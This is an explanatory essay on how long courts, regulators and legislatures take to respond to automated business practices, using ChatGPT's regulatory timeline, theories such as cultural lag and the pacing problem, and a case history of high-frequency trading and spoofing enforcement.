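# How long legal systems take to respond to new automated business practices

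## What counts as a legal response, and how the delay is measured

An automated business practice is a commercial decision that firms have handed to software, such as what price to ask or whether to make a loan. Courts, regulators and legislatures usually take up such a practice only after firms have used it for some time, and the gap runs from weeks to decades. Five older practices have histories long enough to measure:

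- High-frequency trading: programs buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, and no person approves each order.
- Airline reservation and fare systems: computers list flights and fares for travel agents and let airlines see one another's prices.
- Credit scoring: a statistical formula turns a borrower's record into a number, and lenders decide by the number.
- Ride-hailing fares: an app sets the price of each trip, so the drivers on it do not compete on price.
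- Rent-setting software: a program recommends rents to landlords, in some products with the help of data from competing landlords.

AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on other systems with little human direction) are the newest automated business practice. Older cases are the obvious evidence on how soon the law will deal with agents, but that evidence is only as reliable as the dates used to measure the delay, which are harder to establish than they seem.

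### Routes of response

A legal response can use existing law or create new law. A customer, tenant, competitor or public authority can sue a firm under a law that already exists. Here, "general law" means law that covers a practice without naming it; fraud, antitrust and consumer protection law are the usual examples. An agency with rule-making power can also write a rule for the practice, or a legislature can pass a statute. A "specific rule" is anything binding that officials or legislators write for the practice itself.

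Many cases end in a negotiated order. The best-known American form is the consent decree, a settlement that the government and the defendant draft together and a judge issues as a court order. The firm usually admits no wrongdoing, but it is in contempt of court if it breaks the terms. The terms can be as detailed as a regulation, down to which data a product may use. Because they bind only the parties, a consent decree counts as enforcement and not as a specific rule, even where the rest of the industry copies it.

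Applying general law is faster because nobody has to draft anything, but whether it is enough is disputed. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a page that explains the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, says that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough for AI. Its example is a hiring system whose reasons nobody can find out, which makes it hard to judge whether the system treated an applicant unfairly. The Commission proposed the AI Act, so it had an interest in arguing this, but the example is fair because a ban on discrimination does little for people who cannot show that discrimination took place.

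### Five dates

Five dates are enough to describe the legal history of a practice.

- The adoption date is when the practice first entered regular commercial use, which can be years after somebody invented it.
- The trigger event is the crash, scandal or exposé that put the practice on the public agenda. Some practices never have one.
- First enforcement is the first official action against a firm for the practice, under general law or a specific rule. A private suit does not count, though it may well come earlier and matter more.
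- The first specific rule is the first binding text for the practice itself, whether an agency or a legislature wrote it.
- The first specific statute is the first such text from a legislature. It needs two entries, one for passage and one for the date in force, because a statute can sit on the books for years before anyone has to obey it.

When a legislature acts before any agency does, the last two dates are the same. The response lag is the time from adoption to one of the later events, and it means little unless that event is named. The time from the trigger event is also useful because it measures how fast officials act once they are paying attention, separately from how long they took to notice.

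### Lag and delay

Lag is the time the law takes to react to a practice that firms were free to start, while delay is the time a practice waits for permission. A new medicine faces delay because its maker may not sell it until a regulator approves it. Most software faces lag because a firm can release it without permission.

The difference matters for anyone who borrows figures from other industries. The public lives with an unregulated practice during a ten-year lag but goes without the practice during a ten-year delay, so an average over both kinds of case would describe neither.

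### One product, many lags

ChatGPT shows how much the measured delay depends on the choice of event. It does not belong beside the five historical cases because it is a product rather than a decision that a firm has automated, but its dates are unusually clear. OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). The delays below are counted from that day.

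| Days after release | Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 March 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator restricts ChatGPT | First enforcement, under general law |
| 258 | 15 August 2023 | China's generative AI measures take effect | Specific rule in force |
| 334 | 30 October 2023 | The US president signs Executive Order 14110 | Mostly instructions to federal agencies |
| 373 | 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Political deal, not yet law |
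| 610 | 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Specific statute in force, its duties still to start |
| 976 | 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | Duties without fines |
| 1,341 | 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules begin to apply | Enforcement can start |
| 1,828 | 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses are due | Scheduled |

The Italian figure is the smallest because the regulator, the Garante, used a law it already had, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This EU privacy statute has applied since 2018 and does not mention chatbots. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, the Garante acted on the grounds that OpenAI gave people no proper notice that it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, and did not check whether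 users were children. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false. It ordered an urgent, temporary limit on processing data about people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

There was also a trigger event, a bug on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed payment-related information on 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window, according to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023). The order came 120 days after adoption and 10 days after the trigger. The 10-day figure probably understates the delay, because nearly everything in the Garante's findings had been true since launch. The breach, together with months of press coverage, seems to have prompted the order more than justified it.

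On 12 April, the regulator offered in a notice, the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), to lift the limit if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. The company had to publish a clear notice and put an age gate in front of Italian users. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. The service came back on 28 April. The lag had become a delay because, like a medicine awaiting approval, ChatGPT was kept off the Italian market for about four weeks.

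Fast enforcement also may not last. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) reports that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and that the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, day 1,204. The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives the European total as one fine and "zero survivors". An analyst who records only the first enforcement would measure a delay of 120 days and see a quick regulator, while one who counts only penalties that stand up in court has no delay to record yet.

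China's 258 days, by contrast, measure the time until a binding rule for generative AI services took effect. TAG Alliances' *China's New Measures on Generative AI Services* (2023) reports that the Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 11 April 2023 (day 132) and, with six other departments, issued the final text on 10 July (day 222), to take effect on 15 August (day 258). The final text was gentler on business than the draft, so a count to day 132 would measure the time to a text that never became law. The start date is also a problem, because the count begins with the release of ChatGPT abroad, and OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China.

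The American figure does not fit any of the five dates well, because an executive order is neither a statute nor an action against a firm. The Federal Register published *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) under "Presidential Documents", and the president issued it on his authority alone. A successor can revoke such an order with a signature, and NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records that this happened on 20 January 2025. The order took 334 days to issue and was in force for 448 days.

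The European Union case has the most dates to choose from and the most ways to mismeasure the delay. ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) notes that the December 2023 deal was based on a Commission proposal from April 2021. That proposal came about nineteen months before ChatGPT was launched, so the lag from launch to proposal is negative. The legislation itself took about forty months from the proposal to the entry into force date given in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The popular figure of 610 days combines the two histories, counting from the launch of an American product to the entry into force of a law that had been proposed before that launch.

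ChatGPT had some effect on the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT. That chapter is the closest the Act comes to a specific rule for chatbots. Its duties began 976 days after ChatGPT's release, and the power to fine the companies that make the models came a year later.

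Legislators have already postponed the date in the last row of the table. Rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit decisions, were due to apply in August 2026. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that firms would need, and legislators gave this as one reason for the postponement. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the rules were due to apply.

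Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, offers a simple way to keep the start of a law apart from its rollout. Call the time from the product's release to the law's entry into force L, and the time the rules then take to spread D. If coverage grows along a symmetric S-shaped curve, the law is halfway there at

$$t = L + \frac{D}{2}.$$

For the AI Act, Kim takes L as 1.67 years (610 days) and D as 2 years, which puts the midpoint at 2.67 years. The Act's last rules now start in August 2028, so a D of 4 years is more accurate and moves the midpoint to 3.67 years. The formula also implies that starting a year earlier lowers the midpoint twice as much as finishing a year faster, but this follows from the shape of the curve, which Kim assumed. The dates come from one law and the rest is simulation, so the formula is useful for bookkeeping but is not evidence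 about how institutions behave.

All these counts start from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that choice is open to argument. An adoption date is supposed to mark regular commercial use, but OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview. Starting from the paid subscription, which arrived on 1 February 2023, cuts Italy's 120 days to 57. If the practice is the commercial use of large language models in general, the count could just as well start with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the lag would be well over two years. Each of these choices is reasonable, but November 2022 is the conventional one, and its main merit is that anyone can check it.

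### Base rates, reference classes and unfinished cases

A forecaster estimating how soon legislators will write a statute for AI agents can start with a base rate, which is how often, or how soon, something happened in past cases of the same kind. In an invented example where three out of five practices got a specific statute within twenty years of adoption, the base rate for a statute within that time would be 60%.

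The reference class is the set of past cases behind the figure, and people usually argue most about which cases to include. Five pricing and trading systems are one possible class. All consumer software would be another, with a different base rate, because legislators have never addressed most of it. A class drawn from famous regulatory fights over-represents practices that the law did reach, and probably those that caused the most trouble.

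The delay must also be measured to the same kind of event in every case in the class. The five best-known figures for ChatGPT (120, 258, 334, 373 and 610 days) have a median of 334, but this median isn't meaningful because the figures measure the time to an enforcement order, a rule, an instruction to agencies, an agreement between negotiators and a statute.

Some delays can only be given as a minimum because the legal response has not yet taken effect. On 5 December 2026, 1,466 days after ChatGPT's release, the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses had still not begun to apply. They were scheduled to apply 1,828 days after the release, but the EU had already changed the timetable once, so it was certain only that the delay would exceed 1,466 days. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened.

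Cases in which the law has not yet responded have no final delay to record, but leaving them out makes the law look faster than it is, because the remaining cases are disproportionately quick ones. Treating the time elapsed so far as the final delay also makes the law look too fast. Statisticians therefore have separate methods for such cases, which they call censored data.

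## Why law might be slow, and whether it really is

Most writers on law and new technology assume that law responds late. The idea is about a century old. Its supporters have given several reasons for the delay, and each implies a different pattern in the dates of legal responses. Critics think the delay comes partly from how people describe it, or that much of it is beneficial.

### Cultural lag

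The American sociologist William F. Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in 1922. He separated material culture, such as machines and buildings, from non-material culture, such as customs, beliefs and institutions. Some non-material culture, such as factory law, exists to manage material culture, and he called this part adaptive culture. Ogburn argued that people take up inventions quickly because inventions save labour or bring comfort, and that adaptive culture follows later, after a period in which the two fit badly.

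He gave practical reasons for the delay. Most American state legislatures of the time met only every two years. A reform that helps one group needs everybody else's consent, and often their taxes. Governments are further from the machinery than companies are, so he expected companies to reorganise before public law changed. People also grow attached to old institutions, but rarely to old tools.

Work accidents were one of Ogburn's examples. Factories made work far more dangerous in the decades after the American Civil War, and Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* retells his point that the old law of negligence did not adequately compensate injured workers. States began to pass workers' compensation statutes, which provide compensation without proof of fault, around 1910, so the lag was some forty years by this count.

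But the forty years are the time to the best-known response, and others came first. According to *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment*, state legislatures had already passed employers' liability laws, and courts had cut back the defences that employers could use. These changes made negligence suits so unpredictable that by 1910 many employers favoured workers' compensation statutes, which helped to bring those statutes about.

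Pavalko (1989), in *State Timing of Policy Adoption*, studied how quickly the states passed workers' compensation laws between 1909 and 1929. States with a lot of accident litigation acted sooner, which fits the same explanation. So did states where non-agricultural workers outnumbered agricultural ones, as Ogburn would have expected, since more of their people faced the danger. But the presence and interests of capital and labour groups did not affect speed, which is hard to reconcile with Ogburn's view that class divisions hold reform back.

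A more basic objection is that calling a law late requires a judgement about when it should have come. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that talk of lag presented such judgements as statements about time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* similarly explains that the concept lasted because it let social scientists look impartial while taking sides. Measuring response lag as the time between two dated events avoids the problem, but only because it leaves open whether the wait was too long.

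### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a different difficulty in 1980. Nobody can foresee the effects of a technology until many people use it (the information problem), and by then it is hard to change because firms and customers have arranged their affairs around it (the power problem).

Collingridge's best-known example is the motor car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Cities had already grown around cars by the time anyone understood what cars would do to them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is so poor because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as firms build it into products and sell those at scale.

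The dilemma fits software imperfectly. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies its three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether they still hold. The maker of a pricing program can change it for every customer overnight, while a road network takes much longer to change. The contracts, staffing and habits that firms build around the program are harder to change, so the power problem remains.

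Collingridge was looking for ways to keep control possible, though people often cite him as if he thought it was hopeless. He wanted decisions made in small, reversible steps, so that people could learn quickly and mistakes would do little damage. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his work.

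### The pacing problem

Writers on regulation now usually speak of the "pacing problem", meaning that innovation increasingly outpaces the law. Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and business, wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote in 2011 that this leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without any meaningful rules.

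The supposed causes of delay differ by institution. Legislatures have to deliberate, and they often deadlock. Kolacz and Quintavalla, in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, add that legislatures and courts need time to find out what legal issues an innovation raises. Agencies are overloaded, and Marchant argued in 2020 that no agency has the authority, expertise and money to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively.

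Rule-making has also become rigid, which American lawyers call ossification. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how an agency that wants to issue a rule must produce cost-benefit and other analyses, pass reviews inside the government and expect a lawsuit. Its lawyers therefore draft with a judge in mind, and many agencies give up on rules and turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement. If that is right, ossification delays specific rules but could lead to earlier enforcement.

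Marchant illustrates the slowness of courts with a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, over fears that it would destroy the earth. The European Court of Human Rights refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years. The case is weaker evidence of slowness than it seems, because refusing the interim order settled the only urgent question.

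Downes's contrast is also easy to misread. Suppose that a technology doubles in capability every *d* years and that the law always responds after *L* years. During the wait, capability grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

If the law takes five years to respond, a technology whose capability doubles every two years becomes about 5.7 times as capable in that time, and one whose capability doubles every year becomes 32 times as capable. The gap between technology and law can therefore widen even if legislators are no slower than before. A stronger version of the pacing problem holds that the law takes longer to respond to faster-improving technologies, and only this version predicts anything about the length of the lag.

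The stronger version has little historical support. Kolacz and Quintavalla note a common view that law responded more slowly in the past than it does now. Their example is printing, which reached Europe around 1439, about 270 years before England's first copyright statute, the Statute of Anne of 1710. However, Church and Crown censored books and licensed printers to protect themselves long before 1710, and Dickinson therefore uses printing as an example of overreaction.

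### Several problems under one name

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, accepts that new technology often causes legal trouble but objects to the metaphor of a race. It treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress, and she finds no explanation in the literature of why anyone should picture them that way. She sorts the trouble into four kinds:

- Legislators may need a new law to ban, restrict or encourage the technology.
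- Lawyers may not know how an existing rule applies to new conduct.
- An existing rule may cover conduct that it should not, or miss conduct that it should cover.
- An existing rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

In the mid-twentieth century, business computers raised questions about how existing law applied to them. Lawyers asked whether a court could accept a print-out as evidence, and whether stored data counted as the "writing" that a will requires. Genetic testing raised the question of whether a doctor must warn a patient's relatives. Many inventions cause no legal trouble, and Bennett Moses gives the electric can opener as an example.

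The distinction matters for measurement because these problems take different amounts of time to solve. A court or regulator can settle how an old rule applies in a single case, but a licensing scheme usually needs a legislature. Italy's quick order against ChatGPT applied existing law, while the EU's AI Act required new legislation.

Bennett Moses sets aside inventions such as tax loopholes, which lawyers create to get around a rule. Firms can adopt automated business practices for that purpose or for others. A firm might adopt pricing software to save staff time, or because no existing rule clearly covers it. In the second case, the gap in the law is part of the software's appeal, and a long lag in the legal response may reflect the firm's planning as much as the slowness of officials.

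Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, also prefer to classify the uncertainty rather than the technology. They ask whether existing law applies, whether it still achieves its purpose, and which institution should decide. They then distinguish a permissive approach, which lets a practice go ahead while its effects are uncertain, from a precautionary one, which restricts it first. Under a permissive approach, the people harmed have to campaign for a change in the rules, and their chances depend on their numbers, their concentration and their political power. A practice that costs millions of people a few dollars each could therefore go without a specific rule for longer than one that ruins a few hundred well-organised competitors.

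### Law as a cause of technology

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, has argued since the 1990s that law and technology make each other. She rejects the idea that a technology arrives finished and the law then catches up. Courts and legislators decide who can own an invention, who pays when it fails and what counts as proof that it works, and engineers and investors plan around those decisions. Crootof and Ard similarly write that law and technology "shape each other's evolution".

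In biotechnology, for example, the US Supreme Court held in 1980 that an inventor could patent a living bacterium made in a laboratory, two years before American regulators approved the first drug made by genetic engineering. Regulation NMS, a US rule for stock trading that helped to create high-frequency trading, is a closer parallel to automated business practices.

In such cases the specific rule comes before the practice, so the lag is negative. A negative lag does not prove that the rule caused the practice. The AI Act proposal came before ChatGPT's release but did not cause it. To show that a rule helped create a practice, a historian has to show how, for example by finding that firms' profits depended on the rule's terms.

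### General law and early statutes

Dickinson argues that the law is rarely behind, because fraud, negligence, contract and consumer protection law already cover almost everything people can do with a new tool. His main historical example is the elevator. A New York department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857 but removed it because customers would not ride in it. When accidents reached the courts, judges mostly applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A New York court refused in 1880 to treat an elevator as a nuisance in itself, and a Wisconsin court refused in 1895 to treat elevators as imminently dangerous.

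Legislatures then added special rules. Minnesota required licensed attendants from 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and in 1919 New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. The two statutes Dickinson dates came 44 and 62 years after the department store's experiment, although he calls the legal response swift and uses it as a warning about panic. The delay is much better evidence for his claim that general law can handle the early problems than for panic.

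Dickinson applies the same reasoning to modern examples. Chatbots sometimes make false and damaging statements about real people, as when ChatGPT wrongly described an Australian mayor as having gone to prison for bribery. He points out that defamation depends on publication and fault, whoever or whatever composed the words. In 1983 a Georgia court treated it as libel when a phone company printed a garage's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Websites that show a fake countdown timer to hurry buyers break a ban on deceptive practices that is far older than the web.

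In all these examples, the injured person knows about the injury. Someone who falls down an elevator shaft can sue, and so can a mayor who reads a lie about himself. But a tenant cannot easily tell that the rent would have been lower without a particular program, and a rejected borrower may never learn why. Dickinson discusses doctrines for injuries with obscure causes. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, and *res ipsa loquitur* lets a court presume carelessness when an accident would not normally happen without it. These doctrines help only people who know they were harmed but cannot show how it happened.

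Dickinson's case against early statutes relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986 to target intruders into government and similar systems, and a 1996 amendment extended it to practically every computer on the internet. The Act penalised anyone who "exceeds authorized access", so employers and prosecutors could argue that it covered a worker who used an office computer against company policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The Court held that he had not broken this law because he had permission to use the database.

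The story shows that a statute aimed at one technology can spread to conduct its drafters never considered. It is a weaker argument for leaving things to judges, because they were also slow to correct the bad rule. Lower courts disagreed over the vague phrase for decades, and the Supreme Court resolved it 25 years after the amendment.

### The value of waiting

Delay can also be a sensible choice. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the finance concept of a real option to regulation. A firm that may build a factory next year, but does not have to, has a valuable option because it can learn more about the market before it commits. A regulator who waits has the same advantage. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned in the United States, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents are relevant to it. That count is weak support by itself,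 because it does not show which of them apply to a given practice.

Rinehart offers no formula, but a simple one shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a rule has a one-off cost *C* that nobody can recover. If the practice is harmful, the rule prevents harm *H* each year. If the practice is harmless, the rule achieves nothing. The probability of harm is *p*, a year's wait will settle the question, and a harmful practice would last long enough for the rule to be worth its cost. Ignoring interest, it is better to wait when

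$$(1-p)\,C > p\,H.$$

The left side is the expected waste from a needless rule, and the right side is the expected harm during the year of waiting. With *p* = 0.3, *C* = 100 and *H* = 40, the left side is 70 and the right side is 12, so the regulator should wait. If the yearly harm were 300, the right side would be 90, and the regulator should act now.

Collingridge's power problem changes the sum. If a year's delay lets the practice become entrenched and raises the cost of a later rule by *E*, waiting is better only when

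$$(1-p)\,C > p\,(H+E).$$

In the first example, an *E* of 200 makes the right side 72, just enough to favour acting at once. Two people who agree about the dilemma can therefore disagree about timing, because one expects many needless rules and the other expects a lot of entrenchment.

The option to wait is also worth nothing if no new information arrives. A year of waiting teaches a regulator little about software that works out of sight, unless somebody investigates. The case for waiting is also weaker when rules are easy to undo. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) tries to make them so by recommending, as the default for any emerging technology, rules that officials review and update as they learn. Dickinson is pessimistic about this because statutes are hard to repeal.

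### What each claim predicts

These positions lead to different expectations about the dates in a case history.

| Claim | First enforcement | First specific rule | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural lag | Late | Late, after firms have reorganised around the practice | Rules that arrive before firms have adapted |
| Dilemma of control | After the practice has spread | After harm is visible, and mild because change is costly | A late rule that ends an entrenched practice cheaply |
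| Pacing problem | Late | Late, and later for faster technologies | Early enforcement, or no link between speed and lag |
| Several distinct problems | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | One similar lag for every legal question about a practice |
| Law helps make technology | No clear prediction | Sometimes before adoption, as a cause of it | Rules that only ever follow adoption |
| General law suffices | Early | Late or never, and early statutes need repair | Years without successful enforcement of general law |
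| Waiting has value | Early for plain violations | Late after adoption, but soon after good information | A long wait after the harm is well known |

The clearest test is between the pacing problem and the argument from general law. Both allow for late statutes, so the evidence has to come from the date of first enforcement. Private suits need their own date, because Dickinson relies on ordinary litigation as much as on regulators. An early action is good evidence that existing law was enough only if it succeeds, so Italy's fine against OpenAI, which a court later annulled, is poor evidence.

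A regulator that is waiting for evidence can take as long to respond after a practice is adopted as one that is unable to act. Once the facts are known, the first should act while the second still does nothing. The time from the trigger event to the first specific rule is therefore a better measure than the time from adoption, although a scandal can make officials act before they have learned much.

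Testing the claim about faster technologies requires a measure of speed, such as the time from adoption to widespread use, and enough cases to show a trend. Five cases could show only a very strong trend.

Finally, the law can stop a practice before any firm adopts it, either through a ban or because firms expect to be sued. A list of adopted practices leaves out these cases, so it will tend to make the law look slower than it is.

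## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading takes place in shares, futures and other instruments, and American law does not define it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, listed the practice's usual features in 2010, and the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a 2014 briefing for Congress, repeats the list. The firms use very fast programs and place their servers next to the exchange's. They hold positions very briefly, cancel many orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day with almost no open positions.

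### How the trading works

Trading speed depends partly on distance. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a server 100 kilometres from an exchange receives a new price half a millisecond later than a server in the same building, and its reply takes another half millisecond to arrive. Exchanges therefore rent out space inside their data centres, a practice traders call co-location.

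The simplest use of speed is arbitrage. If a seller on Nasdaq is asking $20.00 for a share while a buyer on the New York Stock Exchange is bidding $20.01, a firm can buy from one and sell to the other, earning a dollar on 100 shares before fees. The gap closes within milliseconds, so only the fastest firm profits.

Many firms also act as market makers. A firm might offer to buy at $20.00 and sell at $20.01, earning the one-cent difference whenever it does both. When the price moves on any exchange, the firm has to withdraw its orders everywhere and replace them before a faster trader takes them at the old price. Firms cancel many orders for this legitimate reason, which makes it hard to write a rule against dishonest cancellations.

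The profit on each trade is tiny. *High Frequency Trading*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing, mentions reports of strategies that made money on only 51% of trades but could still be profitable because firms traded hundreds or thousands of times a day.

### Rules that helped to create it

American regulators helped high-frequency trading grow before they tried to restrain it. In December 1998 the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, which let electronic platforms ("alternative trading systems") match buyers and sellers without registering as exchanges. More of the trading in a share could then take place away from its home exchange, at slightly different prices. In 2001 American stock markets finished switching from fractions to decimals, and the smallest price step fell from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. A dealer's profit from buying 100 shares and selling them one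 step higher fell from $6.25 to $1, which was hardly worth a person's time but was enough for a program.

The SEC adopted Regulation NMS in 2005 and phased it in during 2007. Its Rule 611 requires every trading venue to have procedures against "trade-throughs", which are trades at prices worse than a protected quote on another venue (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation*, 2026). Only automated quotes qualified for protection, so exchanges that relied on a trading floor had to automate or lose business.

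Any exchange might have the best price, so brokers had to connect to all of them and buy their data. By 2026 there were 17 exchanges, ten of which each handled less than 1% of dollar volume, according to the investor newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), which draws on SEC figures. Each additional exchange is another place where a price can be out of date for a few milliseconds, and firms could profit from that delay.

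Electronic exchanges and fast computers would probably have produced something like high-frequency trading even without the SEC's rules. Rule 611 has never applied to futures, yet the Congressional Research Service reported in a 2016 briefing that automated systems were on at least one side of 62% of trading in share-index futures between 2012 and 2014, and of nearly 80% in currency futures. Those figures overstate the high-frequency share because they count all automated trading. The SEC's rules did shape high-frequency trading in American stocks, and probably increased it.

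Estimates of how much trading is high-frequency vary with the definition. The research firm TABB Group estimated that it peaked at about 61% of American share trading in 2009. The SEC used a figure of more than 50% in 2010, and a 2016 briefing gives roughly 55%.

### Market access

Only members of an exchange, usually brokers, can send orders to it directly. By the late 2000s some brokers were lending their identifiers to customers who traded at high speed, so that these customers could send orders straight to the exchange. In the "naked" version of this arrangement, the broker checked none of the orders beforehand, although it was legally responsible for every trade.

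The SEC's proposal to end customers' unchecked access to the market appeared in the Federal Register on 26 January 2010 (WilmerHale, *A Return to Modesty*, 2010). The flash crash came 100 days later, so it cannot have prompted the proposal. The commissioners unanimously adopted the Market Access Rule on 3 November. The SEC's announcement (2010) named high-frequency traders among the customers who had begun to bypass their brokers. The rule requires a broker to run automatic checks, under its own control, on each order before it reaches the market, to catch orders that look like mistakes or exceed a set credit limit. Most brokers had until July 2011 to comply.

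The rule does not define high-frequency trading, and it also applies to customers who trade slowly. It is still the closest thing the United States has to a rule specific to high-frequency trading, because the SEC wrote it to deal with orders that machines were sending too fast for anyone to review.

### The flash crash and the circuit breakers

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then quickly recovered. Bloomberg's *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) put the temporary loss at $862 billion in 20 minutes. Exchanges already had circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, but these responded only to market-wide falls and did not trigger that day.

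On 10 June, 35 days later, the SEC (2010) approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 index moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes so that buyers and sellers could find a sensible price. The rules began as a six-month pilot, and in September the SEC (2010) extended them to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds. Regulators later replaced the halts with price bands, outside which no trade can take place. The bands are 5% either side of a recent average price for the most heavily traded shares and 10% for others, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*.

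The response was fast because the exchanges drafted the rules themselves, the SEC only had to approve them, and nobody had to establish what had caused the crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official report on the cause on 30 September, 16 weeks after the circuit breakers. They concluded that high-frequency trading had not caused the crash but may have made it worse. Criminal charges took longer still. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, on American charges that his manipulation of futures prices had contributed to the crash.

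### The ban on spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to give other traders a false idea of supply or demand. Congress banned it in futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act, which the president signed on 21 July 2010, 76 days after the flash crash. Congress was slower than those dates suggest, because Dodd-Frank was a response to the banking crisis of 2008. The CFTC had asked for power over disruptive trading, and the ban has almost no legislative history apart from one senator's sentence noting that request.

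The first person the authorities pursued under the ban was Michael Coscia, a New Jersey futures trader. His trading began on 8 August 2011, about three weeks after the ban took effect, and continued until October. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal judgment, describes one round of his trading in copper futures.

1. Coscia's program offered five contracts for sale at $3.2755 a pound, just above the market price.
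2. It then placed much larger buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750. Other traders' programs took these as a sign of rising demand, and somebody bought the five contracts.
3. The program then reversed direction. It bid $3.2750 for five contracts and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at $3.2770 and then $3.2765, which pushed the price down until a seller accepted the bid.
4. It cancelled the large orders.

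The round of trades took about two-thirds of a second. On five contracts of 25,000 pounds of copper each, a gain of $0.0005 a pound comes to $62.50 before fees. Coscia's programs did this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

The CFTC (2013) announced a settlement with Coscia and his company, Panther Energy Trading, on 22 July 2013, 21 months after the conduct ended. They paid $2.8 million and accepted a one-year trading ban. Britain's financial regulator fined Coscia about $900,000 for similar trading on a London exchange, under market abuse law separate from Dodd-Frank.

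A grand jury indicted Coscia on 1 October 2014 for spoofing and commodities fraud. His lawyers argued that the ban was too vague to enforce, because Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks as though it were an established trade term, which it was not. Prosecutors had good evidence of intent. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "like a decoy", and on one exchange only 0.5% of his large orders traded, against about 52% of the small ones. A jury convicted him in November 2015, the first criminal conviction for spoofing according to JD Supra, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On 7 August 2017 the appeal court upheld the verdict, holding that the statute defined the offence in parentheses.

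That ruling came more than seven years after the ban on spoofing passed. The jury also convicted Coscia of fraud under a statute that does not mention spoofing, so prosecutors might have convicted him without the ban, but they would not have had the charge that matched what he did.

### Cases under older law

Federal securities law, which covers stock trading, does not prohibit spoofing by name, and the SEC treats it as a form of manipulation, according to the Congressional Research Service. The earliest action to describe the offence as high-frequency trading appears to be one by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokers under SEC supervision. On 13 September 2010, FINRA censured Trillium Brokerage Services and fined it $1 million for an "illicit high frequency trading strategy". Nine of Trillium's traders had entered orders they did not mean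 to fill, to attract buyers or sellers. They did this over three months in late 2006 and early 2007 (Barr, 2010, *Fast-trading firm hit with big fine*), about three and a half years before the fine.

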